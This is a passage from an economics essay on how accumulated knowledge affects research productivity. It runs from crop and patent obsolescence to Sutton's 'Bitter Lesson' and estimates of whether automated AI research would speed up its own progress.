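| 3% throughout | 5% | 4% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rises from 3% to 4% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1 |

An economist who left out the loss would conclude that improvements to the crop were being fished out. If the loss is a constant 3 percent, past discoveries help the breeders a little. If pests adapted faster over the period, they could account for the whole slowdown, in which case φ would be 1.

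A large d makes sense for crops and antibiotics but not for a whole economy. Suppose d were 7 percent, TFP grew by 1 percent a year and λ were 1. Halving research effort would cut gross growth from 8 percent to 4 percent, so productivity would fall by 3 percent a year. But workers don't forget how to run their machines because a laboratory has closed. Most of the obsolescence economists measure must therefore be something other than d.

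### Better products and useless knowledge

VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program for personal computers, came out in 1979. Ando and colleagues recount that more than 18 rivals were soon developing new features, and that a program from Lotus Development replaced VisiCalc as the market leader after 1983. VisiCalc's owners lost most of the value of their research, but office workers had a better spreadsheet, and the idea of a spreadsheet was as useful as ever.

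Creative destruction, in which new innovations make old ones obsolete, does not lower A. It is central to the growth model in Aghion and Howitt's *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, where expecting heavy research tomorrow can deter research today, because today's results would become obsolete sooner. Innovators also ignore the losses they cause to others, so an unregulated economy tends to produce too many innovations.

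In *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, Caballero and Jaffe (1993) distinguished this loss of value from what they called knowledge obsolescence, in which new ideas make old ones less relevant to further research. Only knowledge obsolescence bears directly on φ. VisiCalc lost value in the first way, while engineers' knowledge of vacuum tubes became obsolete when transistors took over, because it no longer helped anyone design a better computer.

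To measure creative destruction, Caballero and Jaffe compared the stock market values and patents of 567 large American firms from 1965 to 1981. A firm that made no inventions lost about 4 percent of its value a year relative to its industry. In the drug industry the figure was about 25 percent, although they attribute part of the difference between industries to patents mattering more in some industries than in others.

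Later studies have used other methods:

- De Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2018), in *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations*, used a survey of the revenue that Australian inventors earned from their inventions. Ando and colleagues object that the survey missed most inventors because their addresses could not be found, and that inventors of obsolete products were probably the hardest to trace. That would make the estimated loss too small.
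- Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, estimated how fast the value of past research spending declines in American high-tech industries.
- Ma, in *Technological Obsolescence*, listed all the earlier patents that each American firm had cited and tracked how often other firms went on citing them. If the patents on a firm's list received 1,000 citations in one year and 900 two years later, the firm's technology had become 10 percent more obsolete.
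- Ando and colleagues looked at how much manufacturers cut their own research when rivals did more, and inferred how much obsolescence the manufacturers must have expected. They regard the result as a lower bound, because it leaves out causes other than rivals.

| What loses value | Study | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that stops inventing, relative to its industry | Caballero and Jaffe | 4% |
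| Revenue from an invention | De Rassenfosse and Jaffe | 2–7% |
| Citations to the patents a firm builds on | Ma | 4–7% |
| Past research spending, high-tech industries | Li and Hall | mostly above 15% |
| Manufacturers' past research, 1976–1991 | Ando and colleagues | 12% |
| Manufacturers' past research, 2008–2018 | Ando and colleagues | 32% |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counts. Ma points out that research spending includes the cost of failed projects, which lose their value faster than successful inventions do. The rise in the last two rows is large, but so are the standard errors, at about 6 and 7.5 percentage points, and the estimate dipped to 8 percent in the 1990s before it rose.

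Ma's measure comes closest to capturing knowledge obsolescence because it tracks whether other inventors still build on the same patents. A quarter of firms had little or no obsolescence, while the worst-affected quarter lost between 7 and 16 percent a year. Firms with more obsolescence grew more slowly over the next five years than others in the same industry.

### How useful old patents are to new inventors

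Caballero and Jaffe estimated how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete from a random sample of about 12,600 patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1992. These patents contained more than 80,000 citations to earlier patents, and Caballero and Jaffe assumed that each citation meant the inventor had used the older idea. Their equation allows an idea to become more useful at first, as news of it spreads, and then less useful as newer ideas accumulate.

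News of ideas spread quickly, with an average delay of one to two years. After that, old ideas lost about 7 percent of their usefulness a year on average over the century. The rate rose from about 3 percent in the early 1900s to between 10 and 12 percent in 1990. The number of newer ideas explained the citations much better than the number of years did, so patents seem to lose usefulness because inventors produce newer ideas, not simply because time passes.

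Suppose every idea is equally useful to inventors when it is new, and each new idea makes all earlier ones 1 percent less useful. If we ignore the short delay before news of an idea spreads, the useful stock levels off at the equivalent of 100 new ideas, whether inventors have had a thousand ideas or a million. A constant number of researchers therefore adds the same number of ideas every year, so φ is 0 if A is the number of ideas. But each idea in the model raises the quality of products by a fixed percentage, so φ is 1 if A is quality. Romer's result can therefore hold even though almost all old knowledge has become useless.

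Caballero and Jaffe found that, after allowing for age, an average idea from the start of the twentieth century helped later inventors about five times as much as a recent one. They estimate that the useful stock of knowledge shrank by about 30 percent between 1960 and 1990, and that research productivity should have fallen with it. This puts φ below 1 when A measures quality. The decline is about 1.2 percent a year, roughly a quarter of the 5.1 percent annual fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured for the US economy over a longer period. Newer ideas may be less useful to later inventors because research has become narrower, so that each idea is relevant to fewer problems.

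This result depends on why patents came to cite more earlier work. The average patent in the sample made 5 citations in 1975 and 8 in 1990. Caballero and Jaffe attributed the increase to new practices, such as computer searches of old patents, partly because actual research productivity showed no sign of rising after 1975. If inventors had instead been using more old knowledge, the useful stock would not have shrunk in the same way. In a comment published with the paper, Philippe Aghion suggested that as patents multiply, inventors and examiners may leave out older ones to save themselves work, so a patent can lose citations without becoming less useful.

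### Old ideas that hold up new ones

Old ideas can be a problem when people won't give them up. Lee, Kempes and West built a general model of innovation and obsolescence in *Idea engines* (2024) and compared it with data on firms, viruses and scientific citations. They concluded that firms tend to follow a leader, whereas science moves by consensus and can't advance until old ideas become obsolete.

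If a third of a field's researchers are always working on dead ends, the field discovers less each year, but this lowers δ and leaves φ unchanged. φ falls only if the share working on dead ends rises as knowledge accumulates, for example because researchers take longer to abandon a larger literature.

Obsolescence can also help a field by making room for new products. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors describe this process in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025). In their model, a firm improves its product until an obsolescence shock ends its ability to improve it further. New firms then enter with new product lines that they can improve, and growth continues even though improvement in each line ends.

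Economics itself may work like this. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic's share of new articles rose, peaked and then fell as newer topics displaced it, while the total number of articles kept rising. But they counted articles rather than discoveries. The number of authors also grew faster than the number of articles (4.7 percent a year against 3.2), partly because authors were spreading their work over more journals.

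### The bitter lesson

Artificial intelligence offers a striking case of researchers who held on to the wrong ideas. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), described it in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of research, he concluded that general methods that can use more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem, "and by a large margin". The reason he gives is that computing keeps getting cheaper. He has four main cases:

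- **Chess.** Most researchers tried to program human understanding of the game. The system that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on special hardware and a massive search through possible moves.
- **Go.** Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using knowledge of the game. About 20 years after the chess match, programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
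- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical models that did much more computation won. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Computer vision.** Early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other features that researchers had chosen. Neural networks that learn their own features now perform much better.

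Sutton argues that building in human knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but then progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning. Working on one approach also leaves less time for the other, and he calls the attempt to build human knowledge into speech recognition systems a "colossal waste" of researchers' time.

Later studies support Sutton's argument. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites an analysis of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found that the field had largely followed his principles. It also cites reinforcement learning experiments in which general techniques for stabilizing neural network training did significantly better than improvements designed only for reinforcement learning.

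### What the lesson implies for φ

On one reading, the bitter lesson means that φ is low in AI research, because thousands of papers on chess strategy and the human vocal tract added to the stock of knowledge but did little to help the researchers who made the breakthroughs. On another reading, those papers were never an important part of the stock. The important part is the general methods, along with the software tools and data used with them, and these have helped later researchers a great deal.

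The estimated elasticity of progress with respect to knowledge depends on which methods count as existing knowledge. In a made-up example, a field's total number of methods doubles over some period, its general methods increase by 20 percent, and the same researchers make 10 percent more progress a year than before. The elasticity is 0.14 (ln 1.1/ln 2) if existing knowledge includes all methods and 0.52 (ln 1.1/ln 1.2) if it includes only general ones.

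The case for the low value has two weaknesses. Sutton chose four fields in which general methods had won, and he doesn't count the specialised ideas that lasted. His argument also depends on cheaper computing. He writes that if computing were constant, using human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". The question about r, the returns to software research, is precisely what happens when computing is fixed. So the bitter lesson is poor evidence that accumulated knowledge would be worthless there. (Growth in computing also makes it hard to tell how much of AI's past progress came from better ideas at all, a problem for the next section.)

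The case for the higher value starts from old knowledge that remained useful. Even the neural networks in Sutton's vision example use convolution, a specialised structure that applies the same pattern detector to every part of an image. It was worth designing, and researchers built it in because they knew that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. About a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the essay appeals to newer entrants to AI who would rather put massive computing power into a learning network than design any specialised structure for computation.

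General methods can become obsolete too. The statistical models that beat hand-built speech systems later lost to deep learning. If we count only the methods still in use, we leave out the failures, and past knowledge will look more helpful in hindsight than it did to the people choosing between methods at the time.

Studies that measure A by software efficiency avoid part of this problem. An abandoned technique adds nothing to the efficiency of today's software, however many papers researchers wrote about it. But the effort that went into it still counts in L, so abandoned techniques make research look less productive.

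### How fast AI papers age

If most knowledge in AI soon became useless, researchers should rarely cite old papers. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) examined about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 62 percent of the papers these cited were from the previous five years, and only 17 percent were more than ten years old. Citations to a paper usually peaked a year after publication and then halved about every four years, a decline of 16 percent a year. The patents in Caballero and Jaffe's study lost usefulness more slowly, at 10 to 12 percent a year around 1990.

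The timing also fits Sutton's account. The share of citations to papers at least ten years old rose to about 30 percent in 2014, then fell to about 17.5 percent by 2021 as neural networks and then transformers (the design behind today's language models) took over the field. Singh and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to these two changes.

But the fall looks smaller in numbers of papers, because the average reference list grew by 42 percent between 2014 and 2021. A paper with 20 references in 2014 would have cited about 6 old papers, and one with 28 references in 2021 would have cited about 5. Authors cited nearly as many old papers as before and added many new ones.

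The growth of a field also makes its citations look young. If the number of papers doubles every five years, half of all papers are less than five years old, so about half of any references picked at random would be too, even if every paper stayed equally useful forever. The preference for recent work is not confined to AI. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) examines it in other academic fields as well as in language processing. An earlier study of 25 million papers in medicine, biology, physics and chemistry, described by Singh and colleagues, found that papers were losing citations faster than they used to. It attributed this to the growing number of new papers competing for researchers' limited attention.

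A citation is also a poor measure of use. Researchers cite papers to give credit or to criticise, and they stop citing an idea once everyone knows it. A programmer who calls a standard convolution routine uses decades of research without citing any of it, so the most useful knowledge can disappear from reference lists because it is so widely known. Singh and colleagues say they can't measure directly whether good work is being forgotten, since only an expert can judge which old papers are good and relevant.

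The most-cited papers kept attracting citations long after others had faded. We would expect this if a small core of lasting methods contained most of the useful knowledge, but it is weak evidence, because researchers may also cite a famous paper out of habit.

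## From φ to the AI software feedback parameter

In Romer's and Jones's models, people do the research, and better technology does not increase the number of researchers. But if AI systems did the research on AI software, better software would let the same computers do more research, and progress could speed up even with φ well below 1. The outcome would depend on r, a number that combines φ with λ.

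### When software supplies the researchers

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software while the amount of computing they run on stays fixed. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of research the systems do per unit of computing. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort is proportional to A:

L = c·A

Here c is a constant that depends on how much computing the company has. Putting this into the idea production function gives

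Ȧ = δ·(c·A)^λ·A^φ = δc^λ·A^(λ+φ)

Dividing by A, and writing β for 1 − φ, gives the growth rate:

g = δc^λ·A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as the condition

r = λ/β = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, who produce 2^λ times as much, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. If r is 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, its growth rate falls.

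The table sets λ to 1 and compares a constant number of human researchers with automated ones.

| φ | r | Growth rate after A doubles, human researchers | Growth rate after A doubles, automated researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 5 | × 0.87 | × 1.74 |

With λ at 1, r is above 1 exactly when φ is above 0. The border between standing on shoulders and fishing out then separates accelerating from slowing progress, though it has no special importance while people do the research. If automated researchers duplicate some of one another's work, λ is below 1 and φ has to be higher for progress to accelerate. With λ at 0.6, for example, φ has to exceed 0.4.

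This requirement is much weaker than Romer's, so someone who agrees with Jones that φ is below 1 can still expect automated AI research to accelerate.

Before anyone has automated AI research, economists can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both growth rates are steady, this ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Applying the estimate to a future AI workforce assumes that λ and φ would be the same for machines as for people.

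Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for Ȧ above. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ = β, but they can differ widely elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, λ/β is 0.32 and Ord's r is −1.1.

### Measuring software in researchers

The sign of φ usually depends on the unit that economists choose for technology. Here the unit is fixed, because L = c·A holds only if doubling A is worth exactly as much as doubling the number of researchers. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from the research institute Epoch AI, therefore measures A by the hours of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computing can produce.

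Nobody has data in that unit, so every estimate involves a conversion. Suppose an economist measures training efficiency, T, and finds that it doubles 0.8 times for each doubling of research effort. If doubling T is equivalent to one doubling of the research workforce, r is 0.8 and progress slows. If it is equivalent to one and a half doublings, r is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

Treating better AI systems as equivalent to more AI systems is especially awkward. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli argues that if researchers differed only in how much they produce, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible.

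### Estimates from software research

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

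The data cover 2013 to 2024 and give an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out 1. The data measure how efficiently a program runs, which is close to what the derivation requires. But chess engines do no research, and one of Stockfish's largest jumps came in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, a method other researchers had developed.

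For four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress, so it combined that rate with a wide starting range of plausible values. Two were in AI (computer vision and reinforcement learning), and the others were programs that solve logic puzzles and programs that solve optimisation problems. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, though never by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because the chess data are the best.

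In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this method to three branches of AI. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each branch. Their central estimates were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. The 90 percent intervals, which Chan and colleagues report, were 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

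Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also in 2025, compared how quickly software improved in several areas of AI with how quickly research effort grew, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then tried to correct such estimates for the conditions of fully automated research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) starts from an r of 1.4 for computer vision and makes five adjustments.

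| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: efficiency of training computer vision systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better prompting | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new, larger scales of computing to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software comes nearer to its limits, up to 2030 | 1.2 |

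The last figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine learning experiments and studies of how much more productive the most able people are. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is a judgement (1.2 divided and multiplied by three), not a statistical interval.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper separates AI progress into efficiency and capability instead of converting capability into numbers of researchers. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing supplies on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. The tasks are complements, so slow progress on one holds back the rest. With fixed computing and a fixed number of human researchers, progress can accelerate only if both efficiency and capability have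 returns above 1.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. The automated workforce does not grow if only capability improves, because the company has to spread the same computing over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.51-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.36-fold. Since r is a ratio of doublings, he divides the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 and 0.86, and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

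The 2.51 is a weighted average of widely differing estimates from four sources. The next table shows what r would be using each source alone.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Yearly gain | r |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed test score, after allowing for cheaper hardware | × 3.2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train language models to a fixed performance | × 2.7 | 1.15 |
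| Computing needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | × 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Language model gains that do not depend on the scale of training | × 1.09 | 0.10 |

The first source gets half the weight because it measures the cost of running models, and the other three get a sixth each. If the last source were left out and its weight split equally between the other two training measures, r would be about 1.24.

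For capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He uses the division of research work between short and long tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to computing, which gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

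He then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of draws, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of draws, which makes it the more likely obstacle.

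The table brings the estimates together. The last column gives the φ that each central estimate implies if λ is 1.

| Study | Software | r | Range | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | −0.20 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1–4 | – |
| Forethought | AI software in general | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.17 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.21 |
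| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.47 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.07 |

All the central values of φ are closer to 0 than to 1. They are far enough from 1 to settle the argument between Romer and Jones for software, but too close to 0 to settle whether automated research would accelerate. The rows are also not independent, since several use the same few measurements of training efficiency.

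### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

How fast progress would accelerate depends on λ − β, the exponent in the growth equation, which cannot be calculated from r alone.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with the averages of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The exponent is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The growth rate is ten times as high after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take

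4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the model, all later doublings together would take about two more months, which suggests that the equation stops being believable around there.

The example starts at today's pace, although full automation would also suddenly increase research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. If a researcher's daily work takes about half a million tokens, that output would match the work of about 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way.

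The 17-month figure also depends on λ, which the data barely determine. The next table changes λ and β together while keeping r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 72 |

All four rows fit a history of steady growth equally well. The last row is closest to Forethought's middle assumption of 0.3 for the combined effect of duplicated work and limited experiments.

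### What a λ above 1 suggests

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers overnight would multiply their output by 2.6. The stepping-on-toes effect should put λ below 1, and Tadepalli's model does not allow it to exceed 1.

One explanation is that something else grew alongside the researchers and the estimate gave them the credit. AI companies' computing is the obvious candidate. Suppose the true research input is a Cobb-Douglas combination, with a weight of one-third on researchers and two-thirds on computing for experiments, roughly the split of research spending that Ho and Whitfill use. Suppose also that the true λ is 1. At OpenAI, staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. An economist who counted only staff would get

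λ = 1/3 + 2/3 × (ln 3.7/ln 2.3) ≈ 1.4

The match with 1.40 is partly coincidence, since that figure comes from published papers in three branches of AI, but it shows that ordinary growth in computing is large enough to produce such a value.

If computing for experiments stopped growing, the growth rate would be proportional to A^(λ/3−β), so λ/β would have to exceed 3, instead of 1, for growth to accelerate. None of the central estimates in the table is above 3.

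This conclusion depends on whether better software lets researchers run more useful experiments with the same computing. If the experiments that matter have a fixed size, a company with twice the efficiency can run twice as many. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest training runs, and those runs grow to use every gain in efficiency, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated both cases in 2025. The elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers was 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which would mean that researchers can make up for a lack of computing. It was about zero, which would mean that they can't, when they counted only experiments near the largest scale. Chan and colleagues conclude that the data do not show which case is right.

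### Gains that depend on scale

Growth in computing may also have directly produced some of the measured software progress. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors examined this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training language models with and without individual innovations. They found that some innovations help much more at large scales than at small ones. Two of these account for 88 percent of the gains, on a logarithmic scale, that they extrapolate for 2017 to 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training text.

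They infer that the regular growth of computing may explain the regular pace of software progress better than a steady flow of new ideas does. Tadepalli uses their results as the last source in his table of efficiency estimates. Efficiency rose nearly 7,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale.

The usual measurements assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of the 4.5-month doubling time in Chan and colleagues' example, makes this assumption. The paper notes that it may be wrong and leaves testing it to future work.

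*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability proportionally, but only up to a level set by the amount of training compute, T. If T is 100, raising the quality of algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could then discover much better algorithms without increasing capability, because there would be too little compute to take advantage of them.

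The extreme case probably goes too far. Companies already train at a very large scale, so an innovation that works only at that scale still helps them. But with fixed computing, they stop reaching new scales, each of which would bring its own easy improvements. Forethought adjusts for this by comparing two estimates of how long software efficiency takes to double in image recognition. One estimate is 9 months. The other, from OpenAI, holds performance fixed and is 16 months. This adjustment lowers r from 3 to 1.7.

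### Training models and running them

Most estimates of r use training efficiency, the reduction in the computing needed to train a model to a given performance. But the size of an automated workforce depends on inference efficiency, the reduction in the computing needed to run a model. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for the two kinds of efficiency.

Forethought's conversions can turn a single measurement, a return of 1.4 for training efficiency, into values of r on both sides of 1. Forethought reads research on optimal model size as implying that after a fourfold gain in training efficiency, a model of the same quality needs between a quarter and half as much compute to run. In that case, r would be between 0.7 and 1.4. If a company instead uses the gain to train a more capable model, r would be 2.8, because Forethought values the improvement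 at two doublings of the workforce for each doubling of training efficiency.

Training and inference efficiency have improved at similar rates, but the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is a coincidence, so the distinction between them may still matter. It attributes most of the recent gain in inference efficiency to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If that is right, models became cheaper to run partly because companies kept building larger models to distil, and the gains might slow if training compute stopped growing.

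### Counting the researchers

Estimates of r also depend on who counts as a researcher. Counting authors leaves out people who train models at companies and do not publish, and counting researchers in only one field leaves out contributions from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections (links that carry signals past some layers of a network), which researchers developed for computer vision.

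The choice of which researchers to count can matter more than every other uncertainty. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, while research and engineering staff across the AI sector grew by about 23 percent. If efficiency improved 2.51-fold a year, the OpenAI figure gives an r of about 1.1 and the sector-wide figure gives 4.4. If academic research contributed much to the software that companies use, the true r lies between the two. But a broad count also includes many researchers whose work is unrelated to language models, and if their numbers grew at a different rate, it could equally distort the result in the other direction.

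### What the economists' evidence adds

Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 for the US economy corresponds to returns (r) of 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gives 0.25. These figures don't show that r for software is also below 1. Economy-wide and software estimates of r come from the same equation, but there are good reasons not to compare them directly.

Davidson and colleagues had to convert the 0.32 to about 0.5 before using it in their calibration, because TFP is not measured in researchers. The US figure also averages over the whole economy, including crops and medicine, while the returns for chips alone are about 5. Bloom and colleagues count research spending on equipment as well as on people, whereas r for software measures what more researchers can achieve with the same equipment.

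The economists' work is more useful for its methods than for its economy-wide figure, which gives little reason to raise or lower an estimate for AI software.

### Will r stay the same?

r cannot stay above 1 forever, since no program can do an expert's work on a pocket calculator. Software must eventually reach a limit beyond which the same computers can't do any more research. Forethought's model assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at this limit.

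Forethought estimates the limit by comparing AI with the human brain. It assumes that training the first AI able to automate all AI research takes about 10²⁸ operations and that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴, a gap of four orders of magnitude. It then adds between four and ten more for ways to improve on human learning, such as better teaching material. Allowing for error, it puts the total at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, though it calls parts of this guesswork.

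If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance. Under the middle assumption of 11 orders of magnitude to go, progress would accelerate until software was about 70 times as efficient and then slow down. In the model, there is still a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. Much of the speed comes from an initial jump when automated researchers start work, which is eightfold in the middle case.

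The steady decline in r is an assumption. Forethought concedes that r could fall sooner if further gains required huge experiments, or could hold up until software was within a factor of ten of its limit. It also argues that software may come to resemble the average field, where returns are lower. That argument is weaker than it looks, because estimates for different fields use different units and have no common average.

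Other considerations suggest that r is higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the long first stage of building a language model, and leave out gains from fine-tuning or from giving models better tools. More capable systems might also be worth more than a proportionate number of extra researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that even very many mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

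### Experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have got most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments instead. They suggest three:

- Measure how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. If most comes from data, an explosion driven by new algorithms looks less likely, unless AI systems can also produce the data.
- Give researchers computing budgets of different sizes at random and compare how many improvements they find. This would separate the contribution of computing from that of labour, which history has mixed together.
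- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, companies can search for improvements cheaply, and fixed computing is less of an obstacle.

The last experiment needs some runs at the largest scale, which few organisations can afford. The second experiment would probably show the effect of a modest change in budgets rather than that of a workforce thousands of times larger.

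*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an online post responding to Ho and Whitfill, agrees that current data and models are poor but doubts that experiments will settle the matter soon. It argues that today's AI systems probably cannot do every part of AI research themselves. In experiments, they would use up the improvements within their reach and then have to wait for people, so the results would show diminishing returns whatever the value of r.

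## Do automated researchers change φ?

Applying today's estimates of r to AI researchers assumes that φ would be the same for them as for people, but automation could change any term of the idea production function:

- L rises if a company runs thousands of AI agents alongside its staff.
- δ rises if a coding assistant lets every researcher work 20 percent faster, however advanced the field is.
- λ rises if agents that share their notes instantly duplicate less of one another's work than people do.
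- φ rises if past discoveries slow AI researchers down less, or help them more, than they do human ones.

Changes in L, δ, λ or φ can all make technology grow faster, so they are hard to tell apart at first. As knowledge accumulates, a one-time change in L, δ or λ leaves each doubling of A cutting the growth rate by the same proportion as before, while a change in φ alters that proportion.

### Automation as an offset to β

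Automation can make φ look higher than it is. Suppose AI systems do a share f of research tasks and people do the rest. Davidson and colleagues combine tasks in a Cobb-Douglas function, so with a fixed amount of computing, research effort is

L = (c·A)^f·H^(1−f)

where H is the number of human researchers and c·A is the number of automated ones. Putting this into the β form of the idea production function gives

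g = δc^(λf)·H^(λ(1−f))·A^(−(β−λf))

The exponent on A is now β − λf instead of β. Discoveries are as hard to make as before, but better software adds researchers, which offsets part of the growing difficulty. The table shows this for λ = 1, a true φ of −0.3 and a constant number of people.

| Share of tasks AI does | Apparent β | Apparent φ | Growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | −0.3 | × 0.41 |
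| 25% | 1.05 | −0.05 | × 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | × 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.7 | × 0.81 |

With half the research tasks automated, an economist who counted only human researchers would infer a standing-on-shoulders effect when the true effect was fishing out.

For a whole economy, the offset may not be enough to sustain growth. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) model an economy where machines replace people in research but not in production. Research effort then grows with the economy's output, and long-run technology growth rises from λn/β to λn/(β − λ), where n is the population growth rate. If λ/β is about one-third, as Bloom and colleagues' data suggest, this is an increase from one-third of the population growth rate to one-half. Technology growth still stops if the population stops growing.

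The offset also shrinks if research tasks are strong complements. In a model by the economist Benjamin Jones, a 1 percent improvement in research machines raises the rate of progress by 1 percent times the machines' share of research spending. His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) puts that share at about one-third in rich countries, if all spending other than wages counts as spending on machines. It also cites estimates of how strongly the tasks in a typical field depend on one another. With those estimates, Jones's formula implies that machines a hundred times as good would account for only about 5 percent of spending, so further improvements would do little to offset β.

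In his model, automating more tasks has a larger effect than improving the machines on tasks they already do. If infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, research would at first go 4 times as fast. If it took over nine-tenths, research would go 225 times as fast. His φ is the same whether people or AI do the research, so if φ is below 1, the growth rate falls from its new peak as technology improves.

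### The burden of knowledge

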